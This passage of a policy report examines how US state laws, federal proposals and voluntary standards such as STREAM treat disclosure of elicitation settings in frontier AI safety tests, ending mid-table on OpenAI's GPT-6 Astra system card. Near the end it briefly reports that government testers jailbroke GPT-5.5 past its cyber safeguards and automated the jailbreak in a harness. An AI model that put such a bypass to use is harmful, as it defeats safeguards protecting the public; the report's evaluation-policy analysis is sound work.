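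Most of the legal risk comes from the rule-out claim. A statement such as "The model solved 5% of our hacking tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens" would be hard to call misleading. A cautious developer therefore has some reason to publish its token limit, although dropping the rule-out claim would reduce its risk just as well. The ban may also discourage stronger tests, because a developer that runs one and gets a score of 30% has to deal with the result, whereas without the test it can say it did not know.

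Only California's attorney general can bring a case, and nobody outside the company would see the weak test. The act's whistleblower protections may therefore expose more under-elicitation than its reporting rules. Employees responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and the developer is not allowed to retaliate. Someone on the testing team would know the token limit and might know that a colleague had asked for a higher one.

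Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, even though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller ones.

The fine is small for a frontier company but large compared with the computing cost of a better test, which was at most $24,000 in the earlier example of 40 hacking tasks. The chance of detection probably matters more than the size of the fine to a developer tempted to save that money.

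Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If a developer writes down its token limit and then redacts it, readers can therefore see that something was removed, and investigators have a record of the limit. These safeguards don't cover a limit that was never written down.

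### Testing clauses that did not become law

California and New York both considered stricter rules on how developers describe their tests. California's SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, would have required developers to describe how their testing dealt with modifications made after a model's original training, including fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a lighter framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. They write that critics of SB 1047 objected to new liability for harms, a requirement that developers build in a way to shut models down, and checks on cloud computing customers. None of these objections concerns describing tests, and California could have kept SB 1047's testing clauses without the rest. Winshell (2025),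 in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 itself.

New York went further and enacted such a clause, but repealed it before it took effect. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the December 2025 text, which required a developer to publish a safety protocol before releasing a frontier model. The protocol had to "describe in detail" how the developer tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Those tests had to cover what could happen if someone modified the model, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software.

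These possibilities correspond closely to four of the five elicitation settings. Modification includes fine-tuning, more computing power covers inference compute, and other software covers scaffolding and tools. The sampling budget has no clear match, though extra computing power could allow more attempts. The protocol also had to be specific enough that someone could readily tell whether the developer had followed it.

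Under that version, the developer with the 5% score would have had to explain how its testing allowed for attackers who could use more than 2 million tokens. The requirement applied to the protocol rather than to each model's results, so readers might still not have learned which limit produced the score. But the developer would have found the issue much harder to ignore.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair, since it was unclear how much extra computing power a developer's tests had to cover. In March 2026 the legislature repealed the whole article rather than specify a figure or a method. It aligned the replacement with California's law, which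 does not address extra computing power in tests.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

The amended act uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and revenue of $500 million, but its rules on frameworks are slightly more demanding. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. As in California, the topics include assessing whether a model has reached a danger threshold. A framework that promised only "suitable evaluations" would be easier to challenge in New York.

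However, a framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. A reader could learn from it that the normal limit is 50 million tokens and still not know that testers stopped at 2 million for a particular model.

New York seems to require no more detail in the report on each model than California does. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) lists the required contents as the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of the risk assessments. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) distinguishes the basic report that every frontier developer must publish from the additional disclosures required of large developers. Neither account mentions test settings. The developer's two sentences about cyberattacks would probably satisfy New York too, once it had added the formal items.

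New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to National Law Review, these penalties cover certain misleading statements and failures to follow the developer's own framework, and private parties cannot sue under the act. Developers may redact what they publish but must keep the full text for five years. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, which might make investigations more likely.

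New York also has an office that could fill in some of the missing detail. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to the new Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

An agency's rules normally have to carry out a statute rather than create new duties. DIGIT's rules would therefore be easier to defend if they explained what a framework must contain to describe testing "in detail", or what a summary of an assessment must include. DIGIT could probably defend a rule that a summary must state the token limit and number of attempts, but a rule that every developer must fine-tune its models before testing them would be much more vulnerable in court.

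DIGIT may not need a formal rule to get the information for itself. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that contains "all the information required by the office", according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), so DIGIT could include questions about elicitation on the form. A developer might object that the statement is a registration document. It would also be an awkward way to track individual models, because developers renew it only every two years, when a model changes owner, or when its information materially changes.

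DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules as of early December 2026. National Law Review's guide from late November describes the new registration portal and filing deadlines but no proposed rules on what reports must contain.

Outside testing could expose a weak result without any new rule. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. If the centre got the hypothetical model to solve 30% of the tasks, DIGIT would have good reason to ask how the developer got 5%. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, far more than repeating a hacking test would cost.

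### When the Illinois duties begin

News reports disagree about when SB 315, the Illinois law, takes effect. Infobae and The Paypers give the start of 2027, while Tam, in *United States*, an overview of frontier AI law for developers and their customers, dates the state's annual audits to 2028. Both dates are right, because the law phases in its requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, which predates the signed law and may differ from it in places, sets these dates:

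| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement with the state | Large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | No separate date, so from when the law takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No separate date, so from when the law takes effect at the start of 2027 |
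| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later |

In 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but the state does not require it to have a framework until a year later. A developer could argue that it has nothing to summarise before then. Any large developer that already has to publish a framework in California would struggle to make that argument.

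The transparency report in Illinois has almost the same contents as California's, and Illinois likewise encourages developers to follow best practice without requiring it. The engrossed bill adds that large developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then collect scores from many reports but could not compare them properly without the token limits and numbers of attempts. The two sentences about cyberattacks would probably still comply if the developer also supplied them in machine-readable form.

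### What Illinois auditors check

The annual audit is the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. It must also have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings.

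The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law on frameworks and reports. The auditor must also explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, but does not have to decide whether the tests were good enough to find a dangerous capability. For example, a developer whose framework promises one attempt per task passes if its testers made one attempt.

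An auditor could still look more closely at the quality of the testing, because the same section bans misleading statements. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to consider whether the developer's rule-out claim was misleading, which would be hard to do without looking at how testers obtained the 5%. The auditor would have the right to see the records. But the law does not require it to rerun tests or examine individual runs, so an auditor that wanted to keep the job simple could only compare the framework with the developer's procedures.

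Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general, and can redact the report even if they ask to see it. Illinois officials may therefore know no more than the public about how a developer elicited its model, whereas the EU's AI Office receives a Model Report without redactions for trade secrets.

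### California's laws on auditors

California passed two laws of its own about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which employ people to evaluate AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) mentions no new requirements for what developers must include in their own reports, so the 5% example would have the same result as under SB 53 alone.

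The laws could matter more if California decided what evaluators must examine. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit, and whether evaluators should work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems. A standard that required auditors to judge elicitation would help a reader of the 5% score more than a list of qualified firms would.

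Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan warned that evaluators have a possible conflict of interest, because they sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. Illinois bars developers from paying more for a favourable audit, but this addresses only part of the problem, because a developer can still hire a different firm the following year.

### Federal proposals

The federal government had not imposed comparable duties by late November 2026. According to Tam, bipartisan proposals in Congress would require independent audits, incident reporting and evaluations before release.

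The most developed proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), the draft would have applied the states' approach nationally and overridden certain state laws on AI development for three years. The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

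amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary that supports national rules but criticises parts of the bill, describes how it would divide up the checking. Large developers would publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they had followed it, much as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also need a licensed verification organisation.

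That organisation would judge whether following the framework as written would be adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. None of the three state laws requires this judgement. A verifier would have good reason to reject a framework that allowed tests with one attempt per task and a low token limit, because such tests could miss a dangerous model even when the developer followed every rule. But the description does not mention a duty to publish test settings, so the public might learn only that the framework had passed.

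The commentary's main objection is that too few organisations might qualify as verifiers, which would leave new companies waiting months for an appointment. A shortage could also affect elicitation, since a verifier with a long queue has less time to examine how testers ran each evaluation. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review, which would avoid dependence on private firms but require the government to recruit the same scarce experts.

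The executive branch already reviews some models before release, in a process the public cannot examine. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a June 2026 executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system under which developers give the government access for up to 30 days. The government does not have to disclose how it assesses the models, and the White House said it would keep the framework secret. Officials may learn a great deal about elicitation this way, but none of that information reaches readers of a developer's published report.

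A new federal law could also remove some of what the states require. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any national framework should override state laws because differing state rules are costly and confusing. Illinois's engrossed bill would let developers comply with a designated federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law also required independent audits of their catastrophic risk assessments.

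### Whether flexible rules can cover disclosure

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The history of hacking tests supports this. If legislators had required testers to use 2.5 million tokens, their tests would now produce misleadingly low scores, and some developers would cite the rule as proof that they had done enough.

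*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a related case for SB 53. Legislators risk locking in bad policies if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to verify their claims. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another now works at California's OES, so the group has close ties to both the companies and the state.

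Ziosi and colleagues' argument depends on California being able to verify what companies tell it, and SB 53 does little to make that possible. OES receives summaries, and the attorney general would normally need a reason for suspicion before investigating. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as something it still has to decide.

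The need for flexibility is a much stronger argument against rules about how to test than against rules about what to disclose. A rule that developers must use at least 10 million tokens may be out of date within a year. Requiring them to state the token limit they used would remain useful whatever the limit was, and would leave them free to choose their method.

Disclosing settings would also serve the purpose that Ziosi and colleagues give for SB 53, producing evidence for future policy. Under Kaur's formula, a low score can be strong or weak evidence, and a legislator who saw low scores without the settings could not tell which they were.

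In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel of Stanford University says in the same article that researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Her view is a good reason not to write a testing method into law, but a weaker reason to leave test settings out of disclosure requirements, because readers need them most when methods are unreliable.

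De Mooy's comparison with export controls suggests a compromise for settings that could help an attacker. For decades, the US government has published the technical thresholds that trigger a review, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. A developer could similarly publish its token limit, number of attempts and counting rule, but describe a powerful hacking harness only in general terms.

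A list of settings can go out of date. One written in 2023 might have covered prompts and tools but not whether the harness kept a model's private reasoning between moves, a setting that made a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3. A broader rule could require developers to disclose any setting they know materially changes the score. But a developer that tried only one token limit would not know how much the limit mattered, so the rule would work best alongside a short list of specific settings that an agency could update.

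The choice may soon affect other states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, identifies an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. If those states copy California's list of contents, their laws won't mention elicitation either. New York's DIGIT could offer them a different model without new legislation by explaining what it expects a detailed framework and an assessment summary to include.

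## Proposed standards for describing elicitation in a report

Researchers, OpenAI and several governments have drawn up voluntary standards for what evaluators should report. They broadly agree that a report should describe how testers ran the model, but only some call for numbers such as a token limit. New York's DIGIT could borrow wording from these standards if it decided to specify what a summary of a test must contain.

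### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed list of what a report should include about elicitation. STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its eight authors come from organisations including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Stanford University. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helped lead the drafting of the transparency chapter in the EU's Code of Practice.

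The standard began as a checklist that one of its authors had written for analysing reports on such tests. The three lead authors each expanded it separately, then merged their drafts and sought comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. After five people tried out a near-final version by grading two model reports, the authors clarified the wording. They also changed or dropped criteria that experts had flagged as sensitive, so the standard already makes some allowance for companies' worries about disclosure.

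STREAM has 28 criteria. For each one, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point for giving more detail. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on all 28.

Three of the criteria concern elicitation. They cover the model version tested, the safeguards active during the test (and any attempts to get around them), and the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities.

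To meet the minimum for methods, a report must describe how testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and any fine-tuning. It must also state whether they gave the model tools or scaffolding. If the model worked as an agent, the report should describe the scaffolding, or how testers developed it, and outline the tools and test environment. If testers used a public harness, the report can just name it.

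Full credit requires much more detail about the same methods, including how testers designed the prompts and what data they used for fine-tuning. It also requires "resource ceilings", such as the maximum time or number of tokens, and sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A developer could therefore leave out its token limit and still earn half a point, even though that limit had the most consistent effect in hacking tests.

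McCaslin and colleagues want this detail because outsiders can rarely verify that testers drew out everything a model can do. Readers need enough information about the elicitation to "judge its adequacy themselves". For example, they learn much more from a description of the fine-tuning data and method than from the words "custom fine-tuning".

The standard includes a sample answer about an invented model, in which testers generate five responses to each question and keep the best. They allow 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds per response, compared with 30 seconds in the product. Six full-time researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks, and outside specialists spend another 120 hours on adversarial prompts. A reader could compare that effort with what an attacker might manage. But the staff time appears only in the sample, and a developer could earn full marks for its methods without disclosing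 how much time its staff spent.

Several of STREAM's other criteria would also help a reader spot under-elicitation:

- The report must say whether a low score would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. For full credit, it must give the score range and say whether the developer chose it before running the test.
- It must give a measure of statistical uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs.
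- It must give results under different test conditions, or say that nobody tried any.
- It must predict how better elicitation might improve performance over the next three to six months. If anyone will be able to download the model, it must also give a prediction for the next 12 to 24 months.

The prediction could change how a reader interprets a score just under a danger threshold. STREAM's sample answer predicts that users will improve performance by a factor of about 1.3 within three to four months. If a model scored 16% and the danger threshold was 20%, that improvement would raise the score to 20.8%.

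Results under different conditions show the effect of each change only if the developer makes one change at a time. In STREAM's own sample table, extra scaffolding raises the score from 47.3% to 52.6%. Longer limits and a best-of-five rule then raise it to 63.7%, but the testers introduce both together, so a reader cannot tell how much each contributed.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a regulator would still need a separate rule, like the one in the EU Code, requiring developers to elicit well. The standard also covers only chemistry and biology so far, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' recent reports with the standard.

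### Matching the evidence to the claim

OpenAI's May 2026 proposal, written for outside evaluators, starts with the claim the evaluator wants to make. The right set-up and the evidence to include in the report both depend on that claim.

| Claim | Set-up | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do under strong elicitation | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, elicitation guidance, effort, tokens, cost and time, and why the set-up is a credible stand-in for the claimed ability |
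| How one model compares with another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, efficiency and known limitations |
| Whether safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary in question | The safeguards, the model behaviour at issue, the attack strategy, the harness and the budget |

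A rule-out claim is about what a model can do under strong elicitation, so a developer could not support it with a test designed for comparison, such as a run in ARC Prize's Standard harness.

The most useful part of OpenAI's scheme is the requirement to explain why the set-up is credible. Under STREAM, a developer can report a limit of 2 million tokens and leave readers to decide whether that was enough, whereas OpenAI's scheme requires the evaluator to argue that it was. AISI's results at higher limits would make that hard to argue, so some developers might raise the limit instead.

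OpenAI also wants more numbers than STREAM does. Its list covers turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost, as well as the expected cost of each success where that makes sense. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is

c / p

If an attempt costs $2 and works 5% of the time, each success costs $40 on average. An attacker who can keep trying may care more about that cost than about the success rate. This calculation holds only if each attempt has the same chance of working, and spending more won't help if the model can never do the task.

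OpenAI's proposal does not mention fine-tuning, perhaps because few outside evaluators can fine-tune a closed model. It also makes all these details subject to security and confidentiality concerns but does not specify who decides. OpenAI has mixed interests, since a better harness makes its models look more capable in a benchmark and more dangerous in a safety test.

### Government guidance and evaluation cards

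The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to document each change they make during elicitation, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also keep records of the settings they tried and discarded. A regulator could use those records to check whether the evaluators had tried a better method and dropped it.

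Much of this advice is about what evaluators should record, not necessarily publish. The guidance does say they should report reasoning effort alongside the results. They should also document the number of trials, the rule for combining them and whether safeguards were active.

The International Network also wants evaluators to develop their methods on one set of tasks and calculate the final score on another. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score. Separating the tasks makes sense, because testers who tune a prompt on the same questions they report can inflate the result. However, it leaves small tests with few tasks to score. With 40 hacking tasks, only 8 to 12 would count towards the final score, and solving one more would raise it by between 8 and 12.5 percentage points. Readers therefore need to know how many tasks were in the final set.

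The guidance does not cover tests of agents, although it says that many of its practices also apply to them. This is a large gap for hacking evaluations, where the model usually works as an agent. For scaffolding design, the Network refers readers to other work, including draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of that draft, says that one of the draft's three parts covers how to analyse and report results. NIST invited comments until the end of March and intends the practices to be voluntary.

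Canada is a member of the same network, and its industry department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which sets five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators should also make clear whether a test represents someone asking once or in hundreds of different ways, which would help a reader interpret the sampling budget. But the minimum disclosures do not include token limits, costs or staff time, so a general description would probably be enough to meet them.

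*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on problems with evaluation reporting and proposes a shorter format, a summary card that lists each test with its score, metric and prompting method. The cards are meant to be easy to write and read, and they have no fields for scaffolding, tools or token limits. A developer could add those in a footnote.

The cards have one advantage over a free-form description, because readers can easily see what is missing. The sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, has "N.A." in every field for safety tests, a gap that would be easy to miss in a long report.

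The table compares how these proposals treat the five elicitation settings. It omits NIST's draft.

| Setting | STREAM | OpenAI | International Network | ISED | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Description | Description, with reasons | Out of scope | Only under general settings | No field |
| Tools | Description | Description, with reasons | Out of scope | Only under general settings | No field |
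| Sampling budget | Description of the method, with the number of runs for full credit | Number of attempts | Number of trials and the rule for combining them | Description of one attempt or many | Only as part of the metric |
| Inference compute | Limit on time or tokens, for full credit only | Tokens, time and cost | Reasoning effort, but no token limit | Only under general settings | No field |
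| Fine-tuning | Description if used, with the data for full credit | Not named | Not named | Not named | No field |

A regulator that wanted numbers would probably start with OpenAI's list and take the fine-tuning requirement from STREAM.

### One test and three ways to report it

The hacking example from the previous section shows what a reader gains from more detail. A developer with a danger threshold of 20% gives its model 40 tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt. The model succeeds in 10 of the 200 attempts, or 5%. The three invented disclosures below all describe this test.

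The developer could publish one line:

> The model solved 5% of our hacking tasks, which is below our danger threshold.

A reader learns from this line that a test took place and that the score was low, but cannot tell whether the 5% came from an excellent attempt to draw out the model's abilities or from a model that refused most of the tasks.

A version that met STREAM's minimum for elicitation might read:

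> We tested a helpful-only version of our released model. For each of 40 hacking tasks, we described the target and told the model to break in. It worked alone in a public ReAct harness on an isolated practice network, with a command line and a Python interpreter. It solved 5% of the tasks, averaged over repeated attempts at each.

This is an improvement because the reader can obtain the same harness and be fairly confident that refusals do not explain the low score. The averaging also matters, because an attacker needs only one success and may do better than the average by trying again.

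But a developer that had allowed 50 million tokens could have published the same paragraph with 30% in place of 5%, so the reader cannot tell that the limit was low. The paragraph also doesn't mention fine-tuning. STREAM requires developers to describe fine-tuning only if they did any, so the reader would probably guess that there was none, but could not be sure.

A detailed version would add:

> The model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt. Its success rate was 0% after 1 million tokens, 2.5% after 1.5 million and 5% after 2 million. Of the 190 failed attempts, 185 ran out of tokens. Attempts cost $2 on average, or $40 per success. Two engineers spent three days on elicitation. We did not fine-tune the model, build a harness for hacking or try a higher token limit.

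The reader can now see that the rule-out claim is weak. The score was still rising when the attempts ended, and nearly all the failed attempts ran out of tokens. If each further doubling of the token limit added another 5 points, the score would reach 20% at 16 million tokens. Ten successes are too few for a precise forecast, but the developer has not shown that the model would stay below the threshold.

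The effort figures support the same conclusion. Two engineers working for three days is far less effort than the EU Code expects from a non-state attacker, which it describes as ten professionals working for several months. A cost of $40 per success would also deter very few criminals.

Even this version leaves out how many different tasks the model solved, a number only the developer could supply. The ten successes could be two tasks solved on every attempt, or ten tasks solved once each. If the developer counted a task as solved when any attempt succeeded, the score would be 5% in the first case and 25% in the second, and 25% is above the danger threshold.

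The developer could calculate the scores at 1 million and 1.5 million tokens from the records of the same 200 attempts, without further testing. These scores are less reliable if the model adjusts its pace to its token limit, since it might have worked faster with only 1 million tokens, but reporting them is still much better than reporting a single score.

An agency could require most of this in a few lines:

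> For each test used to support a claim that a model is below a danger threshold, the developer must state which scaffolding and tools the model had. It must report the number of attempts per task, the rule for counting them, and the number of tasks solved at least once. It must also state the limit on tokens, time or cost, and how the score changed as the model approached that limit. Finally, it must describe any fine-tuning or state that there was none, and report the staff time spent on elicitation and the main elicitation methods it did not try.

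The list of untried methods goes beyond the existing proposals. STREAM comes close by requiring developers to say if they ran no tests under different conditions. A requirement to list untried methods would be hard to enforce strictly, since nobody can list every method they did not use, but developers could at least be expected to mention fine-tuning, higher limits and better harnesses.

### Helping attackers

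Some elicitation methods are too dangerous to publish. OpenAI says AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of phrasing requests that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The experts then used Codex to build a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically throughout a conversation. Anyone with the harness would have had a ready-made tool for misusing the model. OpenAI published a general description of what the harness did, which was enough to show how much effort the testers had made.

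The standards offer a similar compromise. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold sensitive details if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. Under either approach, a company could publish its token limit, number of attempts and staff time but send the harness and prompts only to a regulator.

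This works well for the 5% example, where the amounts alone show that the test was weak, but less well when the testers spent a lot on a poor method. ARC Prize's runs with the Standard harness cost more than its runs with the Provider Adapter and produced much lower scores, so a reader who saw only the spending would have trusted the wrong result.

The statement from an independent body could fill that gap, but STREAM does not specify how closely the body must check. The statement should specify whether the body reran part of the test or read a description and found it reasonable.

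This compromise also requires a regulator to receive the details. In the EU, the AI Office already gets a description of elicitation in the Model Report. California's OES gets no comparable account of tests before release, so a developer there that withheld its methods from the public might not have to show them to anyone. California would first need to create a confidential channel for reporting them.

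Amounts can also be slightly useful to attackers, since a figure of $40 per success might encourage someone to try. But once a model is on sale, a criminal can learn roughly what it costs by using it, and AISI already publishes results at different token limits. The public benefit of the figures seems much larger than the risk.

### Trade secrets

Companies have a reasonable interest in protecting a harness that took months to build or a dataset that competitors would want. STREAM tries to avoid requiring proprietary methods, and its rule on independent statements covers these too. The EU and the states also let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

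None of this is a good reason to withhold a token limit. A competitor would learn very little from reading "2 million tokens" or "five attempts", or from knowing whether the testers fine-tuned the model at all.

A developer that keeps its harness secret could publish two scores, one from that harness and one from a public harness. The difference would show how much of the performance depended on the secret harness, and outsiders could check the score from the public one. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by asking evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex.

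Outsiders would still have to trust the developer about the score from the secret harness, which is likely to be the higher one and therefore matters most for a rule-out claim. Fine-tuning results are even harder to check, because customers usually cannot repeat the fine-tuning on a closed model. For these methods, publication cannot replace giving an outside evaluator access to the model.

### Keeping a standard up to date

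McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" and expect to revise it as testing methods improve. Some of their categories, such as resource ceilings, should last.

Other parts of the proposed standards could become outdated. STREAM does not specifically require a report to say whether the harness kept the model's private reasoning between steps, even though keeping it made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that described its scaffolding in great detail might mention this, but one that disclosed only the minimum would not. In July 2026, the International Network still left agents out of scope, although companies were already selling them widely.

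If a law refers to the 2025 version of a standard, its requirements will gradually become outdated, while a law that automatically adopts every future version lets a private group change developers' legal duties. An agency such as DIGIT could avoid both problems by keeping its own list and consulting the public before each update, provided it had staff who followed the research.

### Box-ticking

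ISED warns that overly rigid reporting formats could encourage gaming. A company might fill in every field with text that looks complete but contains little information. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, a reviewer would ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independent had checked the answers, rather than how the test was developed.

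Questions that ask for numbers are especially hard to evade. But some of STREAM's criteria apply only where relevant, and STREAM acknowledges that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has wrongly skipped one. A rule requiring developers to write "none" instead of skipping a criterion would help, because a false answer is easier to punish than a missing one.

A high reporting grade could also mislead people. The developer in the hacking example could earn full marks for elicitation by adding its prompts and sampling parameters to the detailed disclosure, then advertise the grade without mentioning that the disclosure undermines the developer's rule-out claim. McCaslin and colleagues say nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe, but a busy customer or journalist might do so anyway.

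A regulator could discourage box-ticking by occasionally rerunning a test at a higher token limit. If an attempt with 4 million tokens cost about twice as much as one with 2 million, repeating all 200 attempts at the higher limit would cost around $800 in computing. If the score doubled, the regulator would have good reason to question the developer's other rule-out claims.

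## What published model reports say about elicitation

When developers release a frontier model, they usually publish a safety test report, which most companies call a system card or model card. Researchers have used STREAM to grade some of these reports. The grades for 2025 were low on elicitation. A detailed report from September 2026 shows real improvement but still has some of the same gaps.

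### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published them between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed and before any of the four legal regimes applied.

The three researchers graded every chemical or biological benchmark in each report separately. For most benchmarks, two of them graded independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, and took a majority vote in the few cases where they could not agree. They also sent each company its grades and considered any objections.

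Of the 23 criteria in Reed and colleagues' count, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and 8 were fully met by at least one. No report met the other 7, including the one on elicitation methods. Taken literally, this means no report reached even STREAM's minimum for half credit on that criterion. But Reed and colleagues describe the gap as a lack of "full details" and say that many reports contain some basic information, so a few may have come close.

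The reports differed widely on other points. OpenAI's best-described benchmark met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report a good deal by adopting the others' reporting practices.

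The same virology test shows how the choice of answer format can hide progress. OpenAI had o3 pick a single correct answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers would also have needed to know that the easier format might not distinguish the two models.

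These grades cover only the chemical and biological benchmarks in three reports from one short period. They probably overstate how much the industry discloses, because the researchers picked companies that already disclosed a lot. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little to compare. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, so they were grading against their own idea of a good report.

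### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September 2026, eight months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the top two being High and Critical. It placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry. It also claimed that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement.

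The table covers three of the biology tests and one of the cyber tests. "Not stated" means OpenAI's description of that test does not give the detail, though OpenAI may still have used the method.

| Detail | Virology troubleshooting | AAV capsid packaging | Phage–plasmid evolution | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find what went wrong in a laboratory experiment | Predict which altered virus shells will assemble | Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria | Turn known flaws in a browser's code engine into attacks |
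| Scaffolding | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
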